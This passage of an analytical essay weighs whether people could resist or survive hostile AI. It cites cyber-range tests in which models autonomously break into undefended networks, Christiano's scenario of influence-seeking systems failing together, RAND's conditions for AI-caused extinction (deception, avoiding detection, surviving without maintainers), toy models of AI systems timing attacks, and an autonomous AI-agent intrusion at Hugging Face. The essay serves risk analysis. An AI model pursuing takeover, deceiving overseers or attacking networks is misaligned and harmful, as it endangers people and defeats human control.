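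Current prices give a rough idea of what an army of 300 million AI copies would cost. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $11 an hour, or $96,000 to run one copy for a year. At that rate, 300 million copies would cost almost $29 trillion a year, not far below the annual output of the United States. Prices are falling, and the older GPT-6 Astra cost $429 for the same job. The army of 300 million is therefore a forecast that depends on hardware nobody has built yet, but a large company could already afford a few thousand copies, at a few hundred million dollars a year.

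### Attacks on networks with nobody defending them

No one can test Karnofsky's claim directly. The closest measurements come from AISI's "ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model tries to take control without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had raised the success rate to 6 in 10. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

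In December AISI published results for a harder range, "Zero Energy". According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its specialists had reviewed the range's security design and had not planted any route for the attacker to find. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
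|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

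Nobody was defending any of these networks. The first two ranges had no defensive software either, and the models began with access to the network. They also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Part of this objection does not apply to Zero Energy, which had stronger controls and automated protection on its computers. But it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks and, for technical reasons, one of Windows's protections. A mistake in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any passwords. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

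AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This reasonably describes the models' ability, since a larger budget or a human partner might have improved their performance, but not the danger to a particular company, which may have a security team watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

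There is less evidence on whether models can evade a security team. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra separate exercises in escaping detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 52% on these, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. The same assessment found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy has since weakened the finding about hardened targets but not the evasion result, because its attackers had nobody to evade.

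These tests therefore provide much evidence about how well machines attack but almost none about how badly people defend. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions. To test the view in this section, it would also need a human team working without its automated tools, so that it could measure both A and U1 for defence.

### When the first line of defence fails

The first line of defence against an attack is now often automated. Security staff receive far more alerts than they can read, so software helps to sort them. If the software fails, the same staff face all the alerts unsorted, and they may miss the one that matters even if they are as skilled as ever.

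An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender who fails once may lose the network. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. The number of copies Karnofsky describes would therefore matter even if each copy were mediocre. This calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from failed attempts, but a clumsy attempt may raise an alarm and lead them to repair the weakness. AISI's early ranges left out that penalty.

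An attacker could also wait for an epidemic before disabling the software at the pharmacist's hospital, and could attack the repair system too. An ordinary fault might happen on a quiet day, and nobody would try to stop the engineers from fixing it. Records of past outages are therefore a poor guide to how well people would cope with a deliberate one.

Attackers and defenders may not lose their machines at the same time either. A supplier can cut off a hospital that rents an AI model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that an attacker has already downloaded. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the best closed models, which had been six to ten months in its tests in 2025, but said this did not show whether they would match the latest jumps in hacking ability. If they do, switching off the leading companies' models could leave many defenders without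 AI help while some attackers keep models that are just as capable.

Not everyone thought that AI had tilted the balance towards attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting of about fifty experts in July 2025. They broadly agreed that criminals and state hackers were using AI to improve familiar methods, since those methods still paid well. Some expected AI to help defenders more in one area, by letting them find and repair flaws at a speed attackers couldn't match. They were less hopeful about fraud and impersonation, which exploit people's trust. The meeting took place before the AISI results above, so its assessment of attackers' tools is out of date. Its explanation of why defenders adopt AI slowly holds up better, because better models don't remove regulation, integration costs or the need to explain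 automated decisions.

### Christiano's automated systems failing together

Karnofsky's attackers build up strength and then strike together, but *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a similar collapse could happen without a plan. Developers train systems by rewarding good results, and some of these systems may happen to pursue influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, since being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would also keep behaving well once in use, because systems that misbehave get replaced.

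That restraint lasts only as long as people can replace the systems. Christiano thought society might automate so much that people could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then push a few systems into harmful behaviour. Their failures would worsen the original shock and cause more systems to fail. He called this a correlated automation failure. The systems don't need to agree on anything beforehand, because the same crisis removes the same restraint from all of them. Christiano's account therefore requires less coordination than Karnofsky's, but it does require influence-seeking systems to be common.

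Christiano also explained why people might not see it coming. They would catch and correct small failures, as a competent society should. But if they did this well, they might never have a medium-sized failure that frightened them into preparing for a large one.

Nobody has observed a failure of this kind. One part of the scenario, that systems with something in common can fail together, does not depend on AI having goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure, but adds that correlated failure is not enough to establish an existential catastrophe. Someone who predicts human extinction must also explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive in scattered places. Each step needs its own evidence, and Christiano's scenario is much stronger on how failures spread than on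 why recovery would be impossible.

### The arithmetic of shared weaknesses

Engineers use a simple formula for common-cause failures. Suppose that two safeguards protect a system, and that each fails to stop an attack with probability p. A fraction β of these failures comes from a weakness that both share, so it defeats them together. This happens with probability βp. The remaining failures of each safeguard have probability (1 − β)p and are independent, so both occur together with probability ((1 − β)p)². The chance that both safeguards fail is therefore about

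βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two safeguards fails in 10% of attacks (p = 0.1). If none of their failures have a shared cause, β = 0 and both fail in 0.1² = 1% of attacks. If half of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, β = 0.5 and both fail in 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25% of attacks, more than five times as often, although each safeguard still fails in only 10%.

Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness changes the square in the formula to a cube:

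| Share of failures in common (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When the safeguards share no weakness, adding a third cuts the risk to a tenth. At β = 0.5, the third hardly helps, because the shared weakness accounts for 5 of the 5.25 percentage points of risk.

The formula probably underestimates the risk from a deliberate attack. For accidents, β is the proportion of failures that happen to be shared. An attacker who knows that one weakness can defeat every defence will look for it first, so shared failures will make up more of the total than in accident records.

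People are usually the last safeguard, and they are more likely to fail once the automated safeguards have failed, because they have less time, less information and fewer tools. The attack has already passed the defences meant to slow it down, and the failed system may have been the one they relied on to see what was happening.

Suppose that the automated line fails in 10% of attacks, and that well-informed staff with working tools would fail to stop 30% of the attacks that got through. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If losing the automated line also raises the staff's own failure rate to 90%, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The risk would triple whatever the automated line's failure rate was. These figures are invented too, but they show how a company could misjudge its safety by running drills only with all the software working. Such drills measure something close to the 30% failure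 rate, and the company can find the 90% rate it needs to know only by switching the software off during a drill.

Combining the two effects makes the difference much larger. Two independent safeguards backed by well-equipped staff would let through 1% × 0.3 = 0.3% of attacks. Two safeguards with β = 0.5, backed by staff who have lost their tools, would let through 5.25% × 0.9 = 4.7%, almost sixteen times as many. An inspector who tested each automated safeguard separately would rate both companies the same.

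### What the objections concede

Engineers can reply that they know how to deal with shared weaknesses. They can buy from different suppliers, keep backups off the network and use at least one safeguard that is not software, such as a mechanical valve. In the example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the pair's failure rate from 5.25% to 1.81%, while halving p and leaving β at 0.5 cuts it only to about 2.6%. This is a good answer, and it makes the collapse Christiano describes look like an avoidable result of bad design.

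But this reply depends on the design, which somebody has to pay for. Designers can also remove only the shared weaknesses they know about. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. They ran a million tests on each version and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models trained on similar data could easily share weaknesses too, even when they come from rival companies.

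The objection also applies to the attackers, though Karnofsky's comparison with a human population makes this easy to miss. Three hundred million copies of one model are nearly identical, without the varied habits and loyalties of 300 million people, so a method that detects or confuses one copy may work on all of them. The attackers' own β could be close to 1, and defenders might need to find only one such method.

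Other critics argue that software can't hold ground. It can break into a company's network, but it can't occupy a building, guard a power station or search a forest for survivors. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies and operate robots or military equipment remotely. The need for allies weakens his position somewhat, since allies can change their minds, talk to the police or demand a share of power. The critics concede that AIs might take over everything that runs on a network, and how much that includes depends on what people have connected. A country with remotely operated drones and automated warehouses has already supplied some of the physical means AIs would need. The objection also doesn't apply to a human army that still has its AI, because that army has soldiers to hold ground.

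Defenders whose tools will be working again tomorrow may only have to prevent irreversible damage until then. As a rough guide to the time available, Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post also mentions a time of just over five hours, presumably from a faster run. AISI says that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was watching and responding, as Mathur reports. A team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could stop the attack by disconnecting the affected machines, but one that reads its alerts only each morning might be too late. Haigh's advice to British organisations suits a strategy of delay. He wants them to repair weaknesses within hours and to be able to isolate damaged systems while keeping critical services running.

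Delay seems the most practical of the three replies, but relying on it means accepting that people could not hold out indefinitely on their own. Delay also helps only if the restored tools work. If the attacker defeated them through a shared weakness, restoring the same software would let the attacker exploit that weakness again, so the defenders need enough time to find the flaw as well as restart the machines. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence of how defenders manage while their usual tools are unavailable.

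Time can also help the attacker. At a role-playing exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, the players responded to an openly rogue AI by having every server unplugged internationally. Securing everything took them a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have opposed it. The outcome reflects the players' belief that a hidden AI would grow stronger while they waited, so it is weak evidence about a real shutdown.

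Karnofsky expects the same, because the AI copies in his scenario earn money and buy hardware while people hesitate. But hardware needs electricity and spare parts, and at present people provide both. If the machines ran out of supplies before the people did, even defenders without machines could win by waiting.

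## The view that machines need people and people can recover

An AI model needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and at present people do nearly all the work of providing them. Some writers therefore think that machines depend on people at least as much as people depend on machines, because a machine adversary that got rid of people would lose the workers who maintain it. They often add that people could lose their machines, suffer badly and still recover. Each claim needs its own evidence, because machines could depend on people even if people couldn't recover from losing machines.

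### What machines get from people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose estimates Karnofsky used, described what machines would need to manage without people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with all their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, the AIs would have to operate many robots that repaired the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra says that AI systems clearly cannot do this today.

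Machines depend on human help. A data centre with its staff and suppliers runs for years. If everyone vanished, it might run only until the grid failed and the backup generators ran out of fuel, often within days.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), gives examples of work that people still have to do. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under floors to connect them. If a factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

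Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but nobody has done the detailed mapping needed for a count. Even 80 million would be only about 1% of the world's population, so machines depend on certain workers rather than on people in general. A power engineer could withhold work that a machine adversary needs, but a hospital pharmacist could not. She would have to rely on the engineers to cut off the machines' electricity, which would also cost the engineers their own electricity and wages.

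### RAND's conditions for extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, made the machines' need for people part of a formal test in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its authors, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that they did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They concluded that it would need all of the following:

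- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Survival without maintainers matters because society would start to collapse long before the last people died, and the attacker would have to keep operating during the collapse to reach the survivors.

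The researchers tested these conditions on three weapons. Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because there are so many of them in so many places, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers' main doubt about this step, which is that once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends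 on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". They could not rule the scenario out, and noted that a less deadly disease might be enough if it were followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving towns.

They judged greenhouse gases a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise chemical production on that scale and hide it from international monitoring.

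Deception seems the closest of the four conditions to being met. Vermeer acknowledges that developers have already observed AI systems scheming and deceiving. Control over physical systems would take either human helpers or robots capable of general work. Survival without human maintainers looks hardest, because it would take robots that could keep a whole industrial economy going. Vermeer insists that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though he thinks someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

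The greenhouse scenario shows a gap in this reasoning. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for the scenario includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, but not survival without people. People would still be alive and running the power stations while the AI produced the gases, and the heating would continue after the AI had stopped working. The need for maintenance therefore restrains only an AI that has some reason to keep existing, not one that someone built solely to cause extinction.

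The conditions also concern extinction, and an AI could do terrible harm without causing it. Critics of the RAND study object that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day. An AI that took control in a similar way could keep its human maintainers alive and working. Cotra agrees that AI systems might hold power securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The critics' example has a weakness, because the German army had hundreds of thousands of soldiers to occupy the country and an AI might have none. But it shows that machines' dependence on people would protect people much less from being ruled than from being killed.

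### Failed attacks as warnings

An AI that needs people also has a reason to delay attacking them until it no longer does, and some writers expect at least one system to attack too early. In a toy model, a thousand hostile systems each guess how long they must prepare before they can defeat humanity. The right answer is ten years, and their guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest guess attacks first, typically after less than four years. With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven years, and with three, after about eight. The premature attack fails and alerts people to the threat, so the systems that planned better lose their chance.

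In the model, the first system to attack is the most overconfident one, which is probably also a poor strategist in other ways. A patient system could wait until it was almost certain to succeed, but it would risk being discovered or replaced first. Even a system that knew its odds were terrible might attack if it expected its developer to retire it next month.

The result depends heavily on the guesses being independent. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same guess, so they would count as closer to one system than to a thousand. Karnofsky's army of copies might therefore give no early warning. A sudden jump in ability would also undermine the argument, because the first system to attack might already be strong enough to win.

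People also have to act on the warning, and sometimes they do. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 helped hold back nuclear power for decades, although coal smoke has killed far more people. The AI incidents of 2026 drew a milder response, such as OpenAI's short pauses in training. Those incidents were not attempts to overthrow anyone, so a deliberate attack that killed people might well produce a stronger reaction. But an early attack could also fail so badly that people would laugh at it rather than act.

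### Extinction, mass death and lost industry

People who say that humanity would or wouldn't survive without machines may be thinking of any of three outcomes. The first is extinction. The second is mass death, which may kill most people but leave enough to rebuild the population. The third is permanent loss of industrial civilisation, in which the survivors, however many there are, never again have factories, power grids or modern medicine. Butler's imaginary professor predicted extinction. Kaczynski's word "suicide" could refer to any of the three.

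The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to ask whether a collapse would leave a few thousand people or none. But for someone deciding whether to shut down the systems a country depends on, mass death alone would make C enormous, even if the species were certain to survive.

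Luisa Rodriguez wrote the main analysis of whether collapse would lead to extinction in 2020. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, for more than six months. Setting aside how likely such a collapse is, she asks whether it would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She takes three starting points:

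| People killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | wrecked infrastructure, worse nuclear winter | fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of initial survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. She puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at between 100 and 1,000. Falling below that would not make extinction certain. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

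Her argument depends on what she calls the grace period. Food, fuel, medicines, tools and books would remain after the systems failed, and people could live on them while they learned to farm and fish. These stocks would last a population in the billions only several months to a year. She expects people to fight over them until far fewer were left, and the stocks might then last a decade. Between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills, land and supplies to continue. To test whether others could learn, she searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that might have saved several lost expeditions of European explorers, and found nearly all of it.

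Some arithmetic supports her confidence. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, though a 99% chance of dying out seems much too pessimistic for groups that large.

These calculations assume that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez admits that any connection between them would raise the risk. The assumption is reasonable for most natural disasters, since a drought in Peru does not kill fishermen in Norway. It fails for a machine adversary that searches for survivors, because the same attacker would threaten every group, however many there were. Her results are therefore much better evidence about a breakdown or a shutdown than about a war with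 machines.

They are also less optimistic than the table suggests. In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. But if it did, she expects the four billion survivors to shrink to between 10 and 100 million as they fought over supplies, so at least 97.5% of them would die. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. But she says she spent five to ten hours on the part about surviving without food, water and power systems, and she calls her estimates of the grace period very rough.

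Her study does not cover the permanent loss of industry. Some writers fear that a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first, because miners have already taken the coal and ore that were easiest to reach. Others answer that survivors would have ruined cities full of refined metal and libraries with instructions for using it. Neither side has much evidence. A society that rebuilt itself might also collapse again, and each recovery might be harder than the last.

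### Feeding people without industry

The death toll in Rodriguez's analysis depends mostly on food. David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters. According to Rodriguez, Denkenberger doesn't expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even if smoke or dust blocked much of the sunlight.

Denkenberger and several colleagues, led by Jessica Moersdorf, published an estimate in 2024 of how much harvests would shrink if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. They used a statistical model of how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. In the first year, with farmers rationing the remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks were gone, they would fall by 35% to 48%. The worst-hit regions would lose up to 75%,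 while most African countries, whose farmers use less machinery and fertiliser, would lose much less.

If half the harvest were lost, half the population would not necessarily starve. People directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals and biofuel. If people ate all of the remaining half, they would get fairly close to what they eat directly now. But they would have to move it from regions with a surplus to cities with none, without working fuel pumps, and persuade farmers to part with it for money that might be worthless. So Denkenberger's group offers a more hopeful picture than Rodriguez's fight over the supermarkets, but only if governments can still organise rationing and transport, and Rodriguez assumes in her definition of collapse that they can't.

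As another rough check, about a billion people were alive in 1800, when there were no power stations or tractors and hardly any factories. More than eight billion are alive now. If the world without modern machines could feed only as many people as it did in 1800, about seven in every eight would die. The billion survivors would still be a million times Rodriguez's upper figure for a minimum viable population, so the species could survive even though most people depend on machines to stay alive.

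The world of 1800 was U0, though, and a sudden loss would leave people with U1. In 1800 most families farmed and had the horses, ploughs and seed to do it. A modern city has few of these, so the world could probably feed well under a billion people at first. That number might later rise above a billion, because the survivors would have better crop varieties and would know that germs cause disease. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million people by hunting and gathering with the simplest tools, and perhaps as many as three billion by advanced subsistence farming on a mostly vegetarian diet. The number who survived the transition would depend on how quickly people could become farmers.

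### The fragile world hypothesis

Survivors can be robust because they live in separate groups, but most people today don't live that way. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, David Manheim (2018) proposed that a certain type of complexity could itself be a source of catastrophic risk. In *The fragile world hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) went further and suggested that fragility might be inevitable. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a version in which continued technological development makes systems more and more fragile until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

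Ordinary competition can drive the mechanism without a hostile machine or even a new invention. Businesses compete by cutting waste, and spare stocks, idle workers and second suppliers look like waste in an ordinary year. Each cut saves money but makes the business a little less able to cope with a bad year. The pharmacist's hospital made this kind of saving when it kept only two of its five pharmacists. Meanwhile, the systems come to depend on one another. Power stations need telecommunications, telecommunications need power, and both need spare parts from factories that need both. Nobody can see the whole network, so nobody knows how large a shock it can take.

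Manheim presents his hypothesis as a possible case of Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which some technology will devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. Bostrom's best-known example is an easily made weapon of mass destruction. Police could in principle stop someone from building one, but they would have no one to arrest if the danger came from millions of sensible purchasing decisions.

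The hypothesis, as the forum page words it, is less informative than it sounds, because almost anything becomes certain if we wait indefinitely. If the chance of collapse stays at 0.1% a year, the total chance is 63% over 1,000 years and above 99.99% over 10,000 years, even though the world has not become more fragile. If the yearly chance instead halves every century, the total chance over all future time is only about 18%. Whether collapse is inevitable therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the yearly risk quickly enough.

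Manheim's view would be stronger if, over the decades, smaller shocks were causing larger failures, repairs were taking longer, or more industries had come to rely on a single supplier. Evidence that shocks of a given size were doing less damage over time would weaken it. The history of famine seems to be evidence of this kind. Deaths from famine have fallen a great deal since the early twentieth century, partly because trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest. The Covid-19 pandemic also kept much of the world at home without causing a lasting failure of food or power systems. But a network that absorbs small losses by sharing them widely can also carry a large loss to every part of it, so surviving small shocks doesn't show that it would survive a large one.

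Experts disagree about how close to collapse the world would be after a very large shock. Rodriguez reports that some resilience researchers think the economy would fail if 40% of people died or stopped working. She is more optimistic, and most of the experts she interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that critical systems would fail everywhere even if half the population died. Her main conclusion can be right even if Manheim is also right, because civilisation could be quite likely to collapse while the human species would be very unlikely to die out as a result.

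A machine adversary would also be fragile. It would need advanced chips, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, while a subsistence farmer needs seed, water and a hoe. A collapse that killed billions of people might therefore stop the machines first, at least while they still relied on human industry.

### How long machines will need people

People can bargain with machines or outlast them only while the machines need people to maintain them, because robots cannot. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. In his debate with her, Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

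Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots' bodies. Cotra points out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and thinks these aren't very useful mainly because their AI isn't good enough. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and human bodies work for decades and heal their own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a person. Lee once expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon. They worked well from the start, but six years later they still weren't everywhere, though the company that makes them had grown a great deal.

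The time it would take to build enough robots to sustain an AI civilisation depends on how many it needs. If manufacturers make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year, they will have made about five million after nine years and 100 million after a little more than thirteen. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, which fits her ten-year forecast if the doubling has already begun. Lee thinks it would take 100 million to a billion, and he doesn't think anyone has yet built a robot that would count towards that total. The calculation also assumes that no robots wear out, and wear is one of his main reasons for doubt.

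Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so bypass mines and chip factories. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Lee and Cotra agree more about what to watch. Both would look at how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work, and Lee would look especially at their price and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would also track how much of the work people still do in power generation and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Governments could try to keep people in these jobs by law, but RAND, in a paper on advanced robotics and AI, found no straightforward regulation that would limit risky combinations of capabilities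 without hindering innovation.

People could lose their bargaining position well before machines become fully self-sufficient. Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, because in the second case a few willing or coerced helpers would be enough. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher for a long time, perhaps in the tens of millions. But he accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the physical work, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Workers who only follow instructions from an earpiece would be much easier to replace than today's chip engineers, who can threaten to leave because they know things that nobody else does.

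## The view that only machines can defend against machines, and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Some writers think that only machines can defend against machines. Waiting for machines to run out of spare parts might work over months, but an attack on a computer network can succeed in a weekend. People read, decide and type too slowly to keep up with an attacker that works day and night in hundreds of places, so they need equally fast automated defences. On this view, a society that gave up its AI systems out of fear would lose its means of defence, and would do better to spread defensive systems among many owners so that no single failure could disable them all.

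### Buterin's many defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency and software network Ethereum, made the most detailed case for this view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is the scenario behind the Washington role-playing exercise. In one version, a single AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains nearly unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

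Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, telling people promptly that they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a reduction that large would stop measles from spreading. But Buterin's own range for the combined reduction is 10 to 20, and at 10 measles would still spread. The figures are guesses about measures that nobody has tried together on a large scale. Buterin hopes that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk an attack that might partly fail, though he doesn't promise that people would come through such an attack unharmed.

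Buterin admits he is more optimistic about software security than most security experts. He argues that an AI that is superb at finding bugs will find plenty if only attackers have it, but if everyone has it, developers can run it on their own code before release and leave attackers little to find. He supports this with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he got it by asking an AI research tool to survey the subject. To help people resist manipulation, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that serves their interests and warns them of scams and propaganda.

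Buterin says his argument depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control the local authorities, human or automated, that run physical security. It must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. He thinks defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead, so he distrusts plans that rely on a single well-meaning leader and wants capable models, including open-weight ones, to spread. He still favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI, and he calls his arguments speculative.

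### What the defences would have to withstand

Hardening the world in this way has a great advantage over making each AI system safe, because it would protect people from any hostile AI, including an open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed. But human attackers have already beaten many of the available defences. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controls had no internet connection. Keeping critical computers off any network is one of the existing safeguards that researchers at RAND have suggested might keep out even a superintelligent AI.

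RAND's researchers also suggest requiring several people to act together before anyone can open a critical system. If an AI has a 50% chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade five who decide independently, its chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if a forged order from the head of the company would fool either all five or none, its chance is still 50%. The guards then have a common-cause weakness, like the automated safeguards that share a faulty component.

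Filters, sensors and rebuilt software could also take years to install, and governments that don't yet believe in the danger are unlikely to pay for them. Buterin can answer that fast AI progress would speed up installation too, but that holds only if the defenders' AI stays nearly as capable as the attacker's. A defence good enough to prevent extinction might still fail to prevent an attack that killed 1% of people and frightened the rest into obedience.

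### The attack on Hugging Face

A year after Buterin wrote about hypothetical systems, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which used AI to defend itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an AI agent system, which the company believed had acted without human direction. The intruder entered through the systems that process uploaded data, collected credentials, and spread to several internal networks over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

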